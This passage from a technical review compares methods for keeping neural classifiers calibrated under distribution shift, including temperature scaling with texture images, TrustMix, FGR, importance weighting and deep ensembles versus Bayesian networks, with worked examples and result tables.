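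On rotated MNIST digits, the methods with guarantees did better. PreLoad's fine-tuned version had the lowest ECE at angles above 30 degrees, and the infinite-feature extension consistently improved on the Laplace network. But Ovadia and colleagues had found that rankings on MNIST do not carry over to photographs, and the extension's benefit was likewise negligible on CIFAR-10-C.

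## Recalibration and training losses under shift

To handle shifts such as blurred photographs or a new scanner, practitioners mostly use less demanding methods than the models with guarantees. They rescale the confidence of a trained network or change the loss used to train it. Both methods usually rely only on in-distribution data, which limits how much they can help under shift.

### Why a fixed temperature misses the shift

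Suppose that a two-class network gives its predicted class a logit 3 higher than the other class on every image. Its confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-3}) = 0.95$. If 88 per cent of its predictions on clean images are right, the fitted temperature is

$$T = \frac{3}{\ln(0.88/0.12)} \approx 1.5,$$

which lowers the confidence to 0.88. Now corruption reduces accuracy to 70 per cent and leaves the logit gap at 3. The network needs a temperature of $3/\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 3.5$, but the old one still produces a confidence of 0.88, which is 18 points too high.

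On real images the gap usually shrinks under corruption, which lowers confidence, but often not enough to match accuracy. If the gap fell from 3 to 2, the old temperature would give a confidence of 0.79, still 9 points above the accuracy.

A temperature high enough for corrupted images makes the model underconfident on clean ones. With $T = 3.5$, clean predictions that are right 88 per cent of the time would get a confidence of 0.70. A temperature fitted on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images would be about 2.3, giving a confidence of 0.79 everywhere, which is 9 points too low on clean images and 9 points too high on corrupted ones. The earlier failures share this limit of using one temperature for both conditions. Scaling hardly changed the satellite encoders' error under cloud, and it made calibration worse for EVA on shifted images and for the plain network on Criteo.

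One response is to fit the temperature on images that look shifted. Roschewitz and colleagues describe a 2021 method that randomly alters the validation images before the fit, and a 2022 method that learns how temperature should vary across several known domains. The first helps only if the alterations resemble the shift that later occurs, and the second needs labelled data from several domains, which few users have.

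### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared the main remedies on natural shifts, because most earlier studies had used only artificial corruptions.

| Dataset | Classes | Training conditions | Shifted test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | some subgroups of each class | other subgroups |
| Entity30 | 30 | some subgroups of each class | other subgroups |
| CameLyon (tissue slides) | 2 | three hospitals | two hospitals with different staining |
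| CXR (chest X-rays) | 2 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
| RETINA (eye disease grades) | 5 | EyePACS | Messidor and APTOS, from other countries |
| EMBED (breast density) | 4 | one mammography scanner | other scanners and one other image type |
| iCam (wildlife cameras) | 182 | some locations | new locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |

They trained six architectures, including ResNets, a Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt, from random weights on every dataset. They also fine-tuned foundation models, which other researchers had pretrained on very large collections, using four on the natural-image datasets and five on the medical ones. They applied five training losses to each combination of network and dataset, producing 240 models trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

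The five losses were ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing and entropy regularisation together, and focal loss. Entropy regularisation rewards spread-out predictions by subtracting a multiple of the entropy $H(p)$ from the cross-entropy loss:

$$-\log p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad \alpha = 0.1,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. Focal loss reduces the incentive to become ever more certain about easy images. It multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, with $\gamma = 5$ when $p_y$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise. At $p_y = 0.9$ only a thousandth of the usual loss remains.

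After training, the researchers applied four recalibration methods: temperature scaling, isotonic regression, IROVaTS and energy-based calibration. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve from predicted confidence to observed accuracy. IROVaTS combines isotonic regression for each class with a more flexible form of temperature scaling. Energy-based calibration gives each image its own temperature. Only IROVaTS can change the predicted class, and it tended to lower balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

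### Adding texture images to the fit

Energy-based calibration differs from the other three methods in its data as well as its formula. It uses images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures. To separate the effects of formula and data, Roschewitz and colleagues also ran it without the textures and ran the other methods with them. Each texture image had a target of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes.

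The data used to fit the recalibration methods mattered more than the choice of method. On all eight datasets, the methods that used textures had the best calibration under shift, by both ECE and Brier score, whichever loss the network was trained with. Across the models trained from scratch, the difference between fitting with and without textures was statistically significant, but the differences between recalibration methods that all used textures were not. Plain temperature scaling with textures gave the most consistent results and was at least as good as energy-based calibration, which other researchers had designed for shift.

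It is odd that pictures of textures should help a classifier of mammograms, and they helped whether or not they resembled the task's own images. The two-class example suggests a simple reason. Suppose the calibration set contains 1,000 clean images, of which 880 are classified correctly, and 100 textures on which the logit gap is also 3. Each texture has a target of 0.5, so the average target for the predicted class is

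$$\frac{880 + 100 \times 0.5}{1{,}100} = 0.845.$$

The fitted temperature rises from 1.5 to about 1.8, and every confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.845. Under the corruption that reduces accuracy to 70 per cent, the calibration error falls from 18 points to 14.5. On clean images, where there was no calibration error before, the network is now underconfident by 3.5 points.

With temperature scaling, the textures lower the network's confidence on all images. The network still has a single temperature, so it cannot recognise shifted images any better than before. The textures deliberately introduce the same cushion effect, which explains the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found between calibration on in-distribution images and on shifted ones. Across five datasets (Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR), the methods with textures sometimes had much higher calibration errors on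 in-distribution images.

The number of textures determines how strongly they affect recalibration. The researchers used about a tenth as many textures as in-distribution calibration images because this was a good compromise for most methods and datasets, although the best proportion varied. They judged the compromise partly by results under shift. A hospital that has no images from its new scanner yet cannot do this, so for that hospital 10 per cent is a sensible default rather than a tuned value.

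### Losses that help only without recalibration

Label smoothing and entropy regularisation also make a network more cautious, but they do so during training. When Roschewitz and colleagues trained models from scratch and left their outputs uncorrected, combining the two techniques gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination had half the ECE of cross-entropy. Neither technique achieved this consistently on its own.

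After post-hoc recalibration, the special losses lost their advantage, and none consistently beat cross-entropy. The uncorrected outputs from the combined loss were also not significantly different from those of any method fitted with textures. Minderer and colleagues had already found that the benefit of label smoothing on ImageNet-C disappeared after temperature scaling. A user who can recalibrate therefore has little reason to choose one of these losses, but one who cannot should use both regularisers together.

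The study kept the strength of each regulariser fixed throughout, so it does not show the best result each loss could achieve on a given dataset.

### Fine-tuned foundation models and small ensembles

The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than the networks trained from scratch, most clearly by Brier score, which also reflects their higher accuracy. Temperature scaling with textures still improved the foundation models' calibration considerably, and it gave the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight datasets.

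Size does not explain why the pretrained networks were better calibrated. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a Vision Transformer initialized with pretrained weights was better calibrated than one of the same size initialized with random weights. Minderer and colleagues had found no consistent effect from more pretraining data, but all their models had some pretraining, whereas this test compares pretraining with none. Part of the gain may arise because models such as CLIP were trained on web images, which include plenty of clip art and sketches, so DomainNet is probably a smaller shift for them than for a network trained only on DomainNet's photographs.

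Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles by averaging random groups of three trained models. With every recalibration strategy, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models, again most clearly by Brier score. The best procedure for ensembles differed from the best one for single networks in two ways.

Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging always gave lower ECE on shifted images than averaging first and fitting one temperature afterwards. On in-distribution images the order reversed for five datasets. A property of averages probably accounts for this. The highest value of an average cannot exceed the average of the members' highest values:

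$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_k^{(m)}.$$

An ensemble of $M$ networks is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate. If the members are calibrated on clean images, the ensemble tends to be underconfident on those images, which offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this offset.

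The texture images helped single networks but often worsened the calibration of ensembles under shift, notably on RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and worsened it even more on in-distribution images. This fits the same explanation, because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures lower it further. The study's best overall results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member without textures.

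Training the members with both regularisers also improved uncorrected ensembles under shift on all eight datasets, but raised their in-distribution ECE on five.

### Temperatures that depend on the input

A correction could avoid the trade-off if it lowered confidence only on unfamiliar images. Density-aware calibration (DAC) attempts this by measuring how far an image lies from the training images inside the network. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, introduced it as an addition to existing recalibration methods. As *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) sets out, the temperature for an input $x$ is

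$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, s_l(x),$$

where $s_l(x)$ is the average distance from the input's features in layer $l$ to their nearest neighbours. An optimiser chooses the weights $w_0, \dots, w_L$ to minimise the loss on in-distribution validation data.

That last step is a weak point. In an invented case with one layer, all clean images have a distance of 0.5 and all corrupted ones a distance of 1.5, with the logit gap still at 3. Three choices of weights fit the clean images equally well:

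| $w_0$ | $w_1$ | $T$ on clean images | $T$ on corrupted images | Confidence on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.70 |

Only the last row is right for an accuracy of 70 per cent, and nothing in the clean images favours it over the others. Real validation images do vary in distance, and the less typical ones are often harder to classify, so the relation between distance and difficulty can be fitted to them. Applying the fit at greater distances assumes that the same relation continues there.

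Methods based on feature distance also need that distance to rise when accuracy falls. The satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested kept nearly the same features under cloud, so the distance would have changed little. Another objection, from the nearest-neighbour paper, is that DAC ignores the neighbours' labels. It gives two images the same temperature if they are equally far from their neighbours, even when one image's neighbours all belong to one class and the other's belong to several.

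*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies a related idea to 3D object detectors. It compares the density of each detection's features with the densities seen during calibration, and limits how far an extreme value can change the temperature. The limit prevents absurd corrections for outliers, but it also stops the correction from growing under very strong shift.

Energy-based calibration reads the network's familiarity with an image from the logits instead. The energy is

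$$F(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 have an energy of about −3.2, and halving them raises it to about −2.0. Small logits thus produce high energy. The method fits one Gaussian, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified images and another, $P_2$, to those of misclassified images and textures. It then adjusts the ordinary temperature $T_0$:

$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z)).$$

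When $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are positive, energies typical of correct predictions lower the temperature, and energies typical of errors and textures raise it. When an energy is far from both groups, both Gaussians are close to zero and the temperature returns to $T_0$. The method therefore does not protect against the extreme inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

Results for these methods vary with who tested them and on which data. Tomani and colleagues, who developed DAC, report that it consistently improved calibration across many architectures and datasets, including large pretrained networks. Roschewitz and colleagues write that Kim and Kwon, who developed energy-based calibration, reported the best results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C when they combined their method with DAC. In the independent test on natural shifts, DAC helped substantially on EMBED, did little on Living17,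 CXR and Entity30, and made calibration on CameLyon worse when combined with IROVaTS or energy-based calibration. Energy-based calibration did well there, but no better than temperature scaling with the same textures.

### TrustMix and an explicit fallback

DAC changes only the temperature. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) instead blends a trained network's prediction with a fallback. Meinke and Hein's method also does this, but TrustMix lets the user choose the fallback and does not require modeling the density of images. The weight on the network's own prediction, called trust, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data relative to their normal spread. A small neural network with only positive weights converts this distance into trust. This guarantees that trust never rises with distance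 and approaches zero as the distance grows.

For classification, TrustMix blends logits. It treats them as Gaussian and estimates the fallback's mean and variance from the network's predictions on the training data. Blending probabilities with a uniform fallback instead gave much worse results on clean ImageNet images.

Ziomek and colleagues fitted all the methods in their comparison on in-distribution validation data and tested them at severity 5. The table gives mean ECE over three runs for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet.

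| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| DAC | 0.039 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

On CIFAR-100-C, TrustMix had the lowest mean but was statistically tied with temperature scaling. On ImageNet-C, it tied with the uncorrected model. The uncorrected transformer's ECE fell under corruption, much as the newer networks' did in Hekler and colleagues' study, and temperature scaling more than tripled its ECE there. TrustMix was the only method in the table that made the transformer well calibrated on both sets, which a uniform change in confidence could not easily achieve. However, its negative log-likelihood on the corrupted images was no better than the uncorrected transformer's (3.28 against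 3.25).

These results come from the developers and cover a single severity. The clearest gains were in regression. When a network estimated people's ages from corrupted face photographs, the median negative log-likelihood fell from 8.36 to 1.57. A simpler method that widened the predicted uncertainty according to the same distance reached 2.12, so most of that gain came from using the distance and a smaller part from the fallback.

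To test how TrustMix can learn about shift from unshifted data, the researchers also removed either random validation examples or those with the largest distances. Removing the distant ones usually harmed performance under shift much more. The method thus relies on a few unusual examples, as the invented DAC case would suggest, and a small or very uniform validation set may not contain enough of them. Distance was also only a moderate guide to failure, with a rank correlation of 0.32 to 0.40 between distance and the loss on individual images for the three image classifiers in that analysis.

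The choice of fallback is another assumption. The network's own prediction is guaranteed to fade out at extreme distances, so the result there is only as good as the fallback. On ImageNet-C, the fallback alone was never better than the network, even at the largest distances, but blending the two gave a better likelihood than either alone.

### Training methods built for shift

Roschewitz and colleagues tested general-purpose losses, but some newer methods change training specifically to keep calibration stable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, start from the idea that networks rely on fine texture, which often changes under shift. Their method, FGR, removes fine detail from some training images so that the network relies more on shapes. Used alone, this filtering made networks underconfident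 on clean images.

FGR therefore adds a constraint. At each training step it computes two gradients, $g$ for the main loss and $h$ for the calibration error on unfiltered images. If following $g$ would increase that calibration error, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h \qquad \text{when } g \cdot h < 0.$$

For example, if $g = (1, -1)$ and $h = (0, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$. A small enough update then leaves the calibration error on clean training images roughly unchanged instead of raising it.

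Zhang and colleagues compared FGR with eight other training methods. The table shows ECE for a DenseNet, averaged over 15 corruptions at five severities, before and after temperature scaling. FGR's main loss is dual focal loss. AugMix trains on mixtures of altered images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.235 → 0.172 | 0.412 → 0.133 | 0.258 → 0.362 |
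| Dual focal loss | 0.162 → 0.151 | 0.100 → 0.088 | 0.131 → 0.166 |
| AugMix | 0.110 → 0.085 | 0.161 → 0.078 | 0.226 → 0.120 |
| FGR | 0.090 → 0.099 | 0.085 → 0.076 | 0.124 → 0.112 |

Before scaling, FGR was the best of these four on every set. After scaling, AugMix was better than FGR on CIFAR-10-C and nearly equal to it on the other two. Scaling was unpredictable, reducing cross-entropy's error by two thirds on CIFAR-100-C but increasing it by 40 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

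In an ablation of FGR, removing fine detail without the constraint gave an ECE of 0.115 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.098 on corrupted ones. The full method lowered these to 0.007 and 0.068 at almost the same accuracy. Since both errors fell, FGR did more than make the model underconfident on clean images. But its filter imitates JPEG compression, one of the 15 test corruptions, and blur also removes fine detail. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on images that resemble the test images, the problem Mintun and colleagues identified in data augmentation.

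The natural shifts in WILDS are a fairer test in this respect. On slides from a new hospital, FGR had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.122 for cross-entropy and 0.027 for dual focal loss alone. With a small pretrained Vision Transformer, FGR reduced calibration error on such slides from 0.163 to 0.101, but accuracy fell from 82 to 76 per cent. In these two cases, FGR improved little or not at all on the focal loss it contains.

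Temperature scaling seemed unusually effective in the same WILDS tests. For networks trained with cross-entropy, it reduced ECE from 0.419 to 0.057 on satellite images from new regions and times, and from 0.150 to 0.036 on images from new wildlife cameras. Such a large correction can transfer if the network was already very overconfident before the shift, as the rescue robot's terrain network was. The calibration data also matters. WILDS includes validation images from additional camera sites, and a temperature fitted on those would already account for a change of site.

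Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, start from the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had already seen late in training. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for example, had its lowest ECE after about 60 of 200 passes through the data. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the early network and trains a final one whose predictions must stay close to the early network's. The final predictions must also stay close to a set of probabilities based on how near each example's early features are to each class's average features.

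On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, Xie and colleagues report lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on one set of multiple-choice science questions and tested it on three others. On the three test sets, ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.093, from 0.067 to 0.025, and from 0.254 to 0.125, while accuracy changed by at most about two points. One existing method was slightly better calibrated on the second test set.

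This comparison, also by the method's developers, omits temperature scaling, the alternative that takes the least compute, so it is unclear whether a fitted temperature would have produced much of the same improvement. This matters because the differences between older losses largely vanished after recalibration in the independent study. FGR, at least, kept an advantage over cross-entropy after scaling on all three corrupted sets.

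### What unlabelled images from the new conditions allow

The methods so far work without data from the new conditions, but a hospital with a new scanner can soon collect thousands of unlabelled scans. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) reviews and compares methods for cases where such unlabelled data is available.

Many of them use importance weighting. Let $P(x)$ be the density of inputs in the old data and $Q(x)$ their density in the new data. If the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, the average loss on the new data equals a weighted average on the old:

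$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[\ell(x,y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right], \qquad \text{provided } P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x).$$

The user can then fit a temperature on the old labelled images, giving more weight to those that are common in the new conditions. The densities of the old and new inputs are unknown, but the weights can be estimated with a second classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability $d$ of being new, the input's weight is $d/(1-d)$.

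In the running example, suppose that 90 per cent of the images in the clean validation set were clear and 10 per cent were hazy. The network was 90 per cent accurate on the clear images and 70 per cent accurate on the hazy ones, so its overall accuracy was 88 per cent. At the new site, 60 per cent of the images are hazy, so each hazy validation image gets a weight of $0.6/0.1 = 6$ and each clear one a weight of $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$. The weighted accuracy is 78 per cent, which is exactly what the network will achieve at the new site, and the fitted temperature rises from 1.5 to 2.4.

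Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Out of 1,000 validation images, the 100 hazy ones now carry 60 per cent of the total weight, so the weighted average is about as uncertain as an unweighted average of 265 images. If the validation set contained no hazy images, weighting could not estimate the error rate on them. This is a serious obstacle under strong corruption, which often produces images unlike any in the old data.

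Two of the calibration methods Moreo compares use these weights. CPCS minimises an upper bound on the calibration error in the new conditions. TransCal minimises a weighted estimate of ECE designed to have less bias and variance.

The assumption about labels, known as covariate shift, can also fail. During an epidemic, the same ambiguous X-ray is more likely to show pneumonia than it was the year before because the disease is more common, although the appearance of sick and healthy lungs has not changed. This is called label shift, and it requires different corrections, such as LasCal, which also fits a temperature. It is not always possible to distinguish covariate shift from label shift using unlabelled images alone. When both the appearance of images and the class frequencies change, as in half of the datasets that Roschewitz and colleagues used, neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

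Moreo also proves that recalibrating a classifier to unlabelled data is as hard as predicting its accuracy on them. The proof covers two classes and assumes perfect methods. In one direction, a method that can calibrate a classifier for any unlabelled set can also be used to predict its accuracy without new labels. Applying the method separately to the inputs the classifier labels positive and to those it labels negative gives the number of correct predictions in each group. If the classifier labels 60 of 100 inputs positive, and their calibrated probabilities of being positive average 0.8, about 48 of them are truly positive. If the probabilities for the other 40 average 0.1, about 36 of those are truly negative. The accuracy is therefore about 84 per cent.

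Conversely, a perfect predictor of accuracy can be used to calibrate the classifier. The user groups inputs with the same score, predicts the accuracy in each group and converts it into the share of positives, which becomes the new probability. Practical versions use an existing accuracy predictor instead of a perfect one. For example, average thresholded confidence sets a threshold so that the share of old predictions above it equals the old accuracy, then estimates the new accuracy as the share of new predictions above the same threshold.

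To simulate covariate shift, Moreo fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using film reviews from two websites and business reviews from a third. The test sets ranged from all reviews coming from the training source to all coming from another. Methods borrowed from accuracy prediction and from the estimation of class frequencies were often competitive with dedicated calibration methods and sometimes better. The comparison includes Moreo's own new methods. It covers only two-class problems, so it does not show how the methods would rank for image classifiers with hundreds of classes.

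The equivalence also limits what recalibration can achieve. A method that restored calibration under every shift from unlabelled data alone would also give the classifier's accuracy under every shift, even when the same images come with different labels. No method can do that, because unlabelled images don't determine their labels, so each method relies on an assumption about how the new conditions differ from the old.

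## Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks compared

An ensemble relies on its members disagreeing about the images they are likely to get wrong, rather than on correcting the output of one network. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were the most robust method on most measures. Later studies, which added newer Bayesian methods, natural shifts and fine-tuned networks, support that finding for images but mostly not for text.

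### How averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three networks classify a photograph of a cat. On the sharp photograph they give "cat" probabilities of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.95. On a blurred copy their outputs are:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

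The three networks' confidences are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60, which average 0.70, but the ensemble's confidence is 0.60. Network B accounts for the whole difference. It gives 0.60 to "dog" and 0.30 to "cat", and averaging over three networks reduces that gap of 0.30 to 0.10.

In general, let $k^*$ be the class the ensemble predicts and $p_k^{(m)}$ the probability that member $m$ of $M$ gives to class $k$. Then

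$$\text{mean confidence of members} - \text{confidence of ensemble} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl(\max_k p_k^{(m)} - p_{k^*}^{(m)}\Bigr).$$

Each term is zero for a member that also predicts $k^*$ and positive for a member that predicts another class. So the ensemble is less confident than its members are on average only when at least one of them predicts a different class. If three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, they differ in confidence but all predict "cat", so the ensemble's confidence is their average, 0.73.

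The formula also shows that averaging fails when the networks make the same mistake. If the blur hides the cat's ears and all three networks predict "dog" with a probability of about 0.90, the ensemble does too. Networks with the same architecture and training images often learn to rely on the same features, so they are likely to share some mistakes. Dropout and Bayesian networks have the same weakness because they average in the same way over several versions of one network.

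### How much real ensembles disagree

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared plain ensembles with a range of Bayesian methods on CIFAR-10-C and six datasets from WILDS. They trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 from random weights. For five of the WILDS datasets they fine-tuned pretrained networks, usually building each ensemble from five of them:

- iWildCam, with photographs of 182 animal species from new camera locations
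- FMoW, with satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use from other years
- RxRx1, with microscope images of cells after one of 1,139 genetic treatments, from new laboratory batches
- Amazon, with product reviews by new reviewers, which the network rates from one to five stars
- CivilComments, with online comments to label as toxic or not, scored on the demographic group where accuracy is lowest

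The study reports accuracy and the signed gap, which together give the mean confidence.

| Test data | Confidence, single | Confidence, ensemble | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 0.906 | 0.808 | 0.689 | 0.733 |
| iWildCam | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.708 | 0.752 |
| FMoW | 0.871 | 0.697 | 0.518 | 0.569 |
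| RxRx1 | 0.345 | 0.183 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Amazon | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 0.773 | 0.768 | 0.420 | 0.419 |

Averaging lowered confidence by about 0.03 on clean CIFAR-10 images and by about 0.10 under the strongest corruption, because the members disagreed more on corrupted images. Averaging also raised accuracy under that corruption, so the signed gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.217 to 0.075. Lower confidence accounts for about 70 per cent of that improvement and higher accuracy for the rest.

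On the two text datasets, averaging the ensemble members' predictions changed almost nothing, so the members must have made nearly the same mistakes. In the worst group of comments, the ensemble was right 42 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 77 per cent.

### Bayesian methods on corrupted images

Seligmann and colleagues also tested methods missing from the 2019 study. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves a network's weights at several points late in training and fits a Gaussian to them. SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the exact Bayesian distribution over the weights if it runs long enough, but it is far too slow for routine use. The researchers used HMC samples published by another group. They also built ensembles of the Bayesian networks, such as several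 separately trained SWAG networks.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The last three columns are for severity 5.

| Method | Signed gap, clean | Signed gap, corrupted | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | +0.045 | +0.217 | 0.689 | 1.49 |
| Dropout | −0.007 | +0.141 | 0.629 | 1.31 |
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.040 | +0.203 | 0.690 | 1.43 |
| Variational inference | +0.046 | +0.268 | 0.584 | 2.41 |
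| SWAG | −0.042 | +0.012 | 0.696 | 0.93 |
| SNGP | −0.076 | +0.017 | 0.657 | 1.26 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.003 | +0.075 | 0.733 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | −0.031 | +0.069 | 0.666 | 1.06 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | −0.099 | −0.082 | 0.728 | 0.84 |
| HMC | −0.068 | +0.054 | 0.592 | 1.23 |

A single SWAG network had about the same NLL as the deep ensemble at this severity, although it was less accurate. Some of its good calibration came from starting out underconfident on clean images, but corruption also raised its signed gap by only 0.054, compared with 0.078 for the ensemble and 0.172 for the plain network. The ensemble had a clearly lower NLL than SWAG on clean images (0.174 against 0.250) and at severity 3 (0.518 against 0.593).

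The ensemble of SWAG networks had the best likelihood under the strongest corruption. Its confidence was roughly ten percentage points below its accuracy on clean images and at every corruption severity tested. A temperature below 1 might correct much of this underconfidence, but Seligmann and colleagues did not try one.

Dropout had the lowest ECE on clean images (0.008) and a slightly lower ECE than the ensemble at severity 1. At severity 5, its accuracy was six points below the plain network's, and it had become clearly overconfident. In 2019, dropout had also done best on the mildly corrupted sets but fallen behind on the most corrupted ones.

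The results for variational inference depend heavily on the version. The standard version in the table did worse than the plain network, although in 2019 a similar method had the second-best Brier score on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Rank-1 variational inference, a newer version that learns distributions over only a few numbers per layer, had an ECE of 0.028 and an NLL of 1.01 at severity 5.

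### Natural shifts in images

On the three image classification datasets from WILDS, every method's ECE and NLL are for the shifted test set.

| Method | iWildCam, ECE | iWildCam, NLL | FMoW, ECE | FMoW, NLL | RxRx1, ECE | RxRx1, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.140 | 1.51 | 0.353 | 3.50 | 0.262 | 7.20 |
| Dropout | 0.138 | 1.46 | 0.349 | 3.49 | 0.288 | 7.50 |
| SWAG | 0.117 | 1.32 | 0.327 | 3.15 | 0.301 | 7.55 |
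| Last-layer variational inference | 0.097 | 1.54 | 0.293 | 4.25 | 0.045 | 6.84 |
| SNGP | 0.160 | 1.46 | 0.179 | 2.47 | 0.273 | 7.07 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 1.07 | 0.128 | 2.14 | 0.071 | 5.68 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.014 | 1.03 | 0.122 | 2.15 | 0.081 | 5.84 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 0.033 | 1.01 | 0.124 | 2.02 | 0.085 | 5.82 |

Ensembles had a better NLL than any individual network in the table on all three datasets. Making the ensemble members Bayesian added little. Using SWAG members improved NLL slightly on iWildCam and FMoW, but the plain ensemble was best on RxRx1. SWAG's success on corrupted CIFAR-10 images did not carry over to these datasets. Without ensembling, it was only slightly better than the plain network on two of them and worse on the third.

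RxRx1 is so hard that the plain network's NLL was worse than 7.04, which is what a uniform guess over the 1,139 classes would score. The low ECE of last-layer variational inference on this dataset is misleading, because its accuracy was only 3.8 per cent. Another variational method, iVON, had an ECE of 0.009 and an accuracy of 0.3 per cent.

Averages also hide large differences within a dataset. On FMoW, the ensemble's ECE was 0.128 overall but 0.271 in the region where it was least accurate. Its accuracy there was 34 per cent, while its average confidence was 61 per cent.

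In PovertyMap, the sixth dataset, a network estimates household wealth in African regions from satellite images. Seligmann and colleagues measured how often the true value fell inside the network's prediction intervals. On average, this frequency differed from the intervals' stated probability by 0.382 for the plain network, 0.283 for the ensemble and 0.212 for Rank-1 variational inference. All were overconfident. Rank-1 variational inference was better calibrated than the ensemble on this task, though the methods hardly differed in accuracy.

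Three details of the study limit how far its results on WILDS apply elsewhere:

- **Batch normalisation.** The networks normalised each test batch by its own statistics instead of those stored from training. This adapts a network to the new conditions, and it requires images from those conditions to arrive in batches. On the hospital slides in WILDS, the change removed the entire loss of accuracy under shift, so the researchers left that dataset out of the main comparison.
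- **Tuning.** They tuned some settings on shifted validation data where WILDS provides them, which may favour methods with more settings to tune.
- **Overlapping ensembles.** They trained six networks for most datasets and left out a different one for each ensemble. Any two of these ensembles share four of their five members, so the reported error bars understate how much a fresh ensemble could differ.

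The size of the improvement on images makes it unlikely that the last point changes the ranking of ensembles over single networks.

### Why ensembles failed on text

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because every member started from the same pretrained language model, DistilBERT, and reached a similar solution. That cannot be the full explanation, because the members of the image ensembles also started from the same pretrained network, with only their last layers differing. Training took a similar number of steps on iWildCam (97,000) and CivilComments (84,000), but the learning rate was three times higher on iWildCam, so its networks may have become more different from one another.

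Lehmann and colleagues tested ensembles whose members shared even more, with five linear classifiers using the same frozen features. Averaging the classifiers lowered ECE only slightly under cloud, and the effects on other scores were also inconsistent. For a ConvNeXt encoder, the ensemble raised NLL by 0.17 at cloud severity 3 and by 0.80 at severity 5. For the satellite encoder Prithvi, it lowered NLL by 3.3 at severity 5 but raised both ECE and the Brier score. The ensemble probably made some extremely confident errors, which dominate NLL, less confident without improving the predictions overall.

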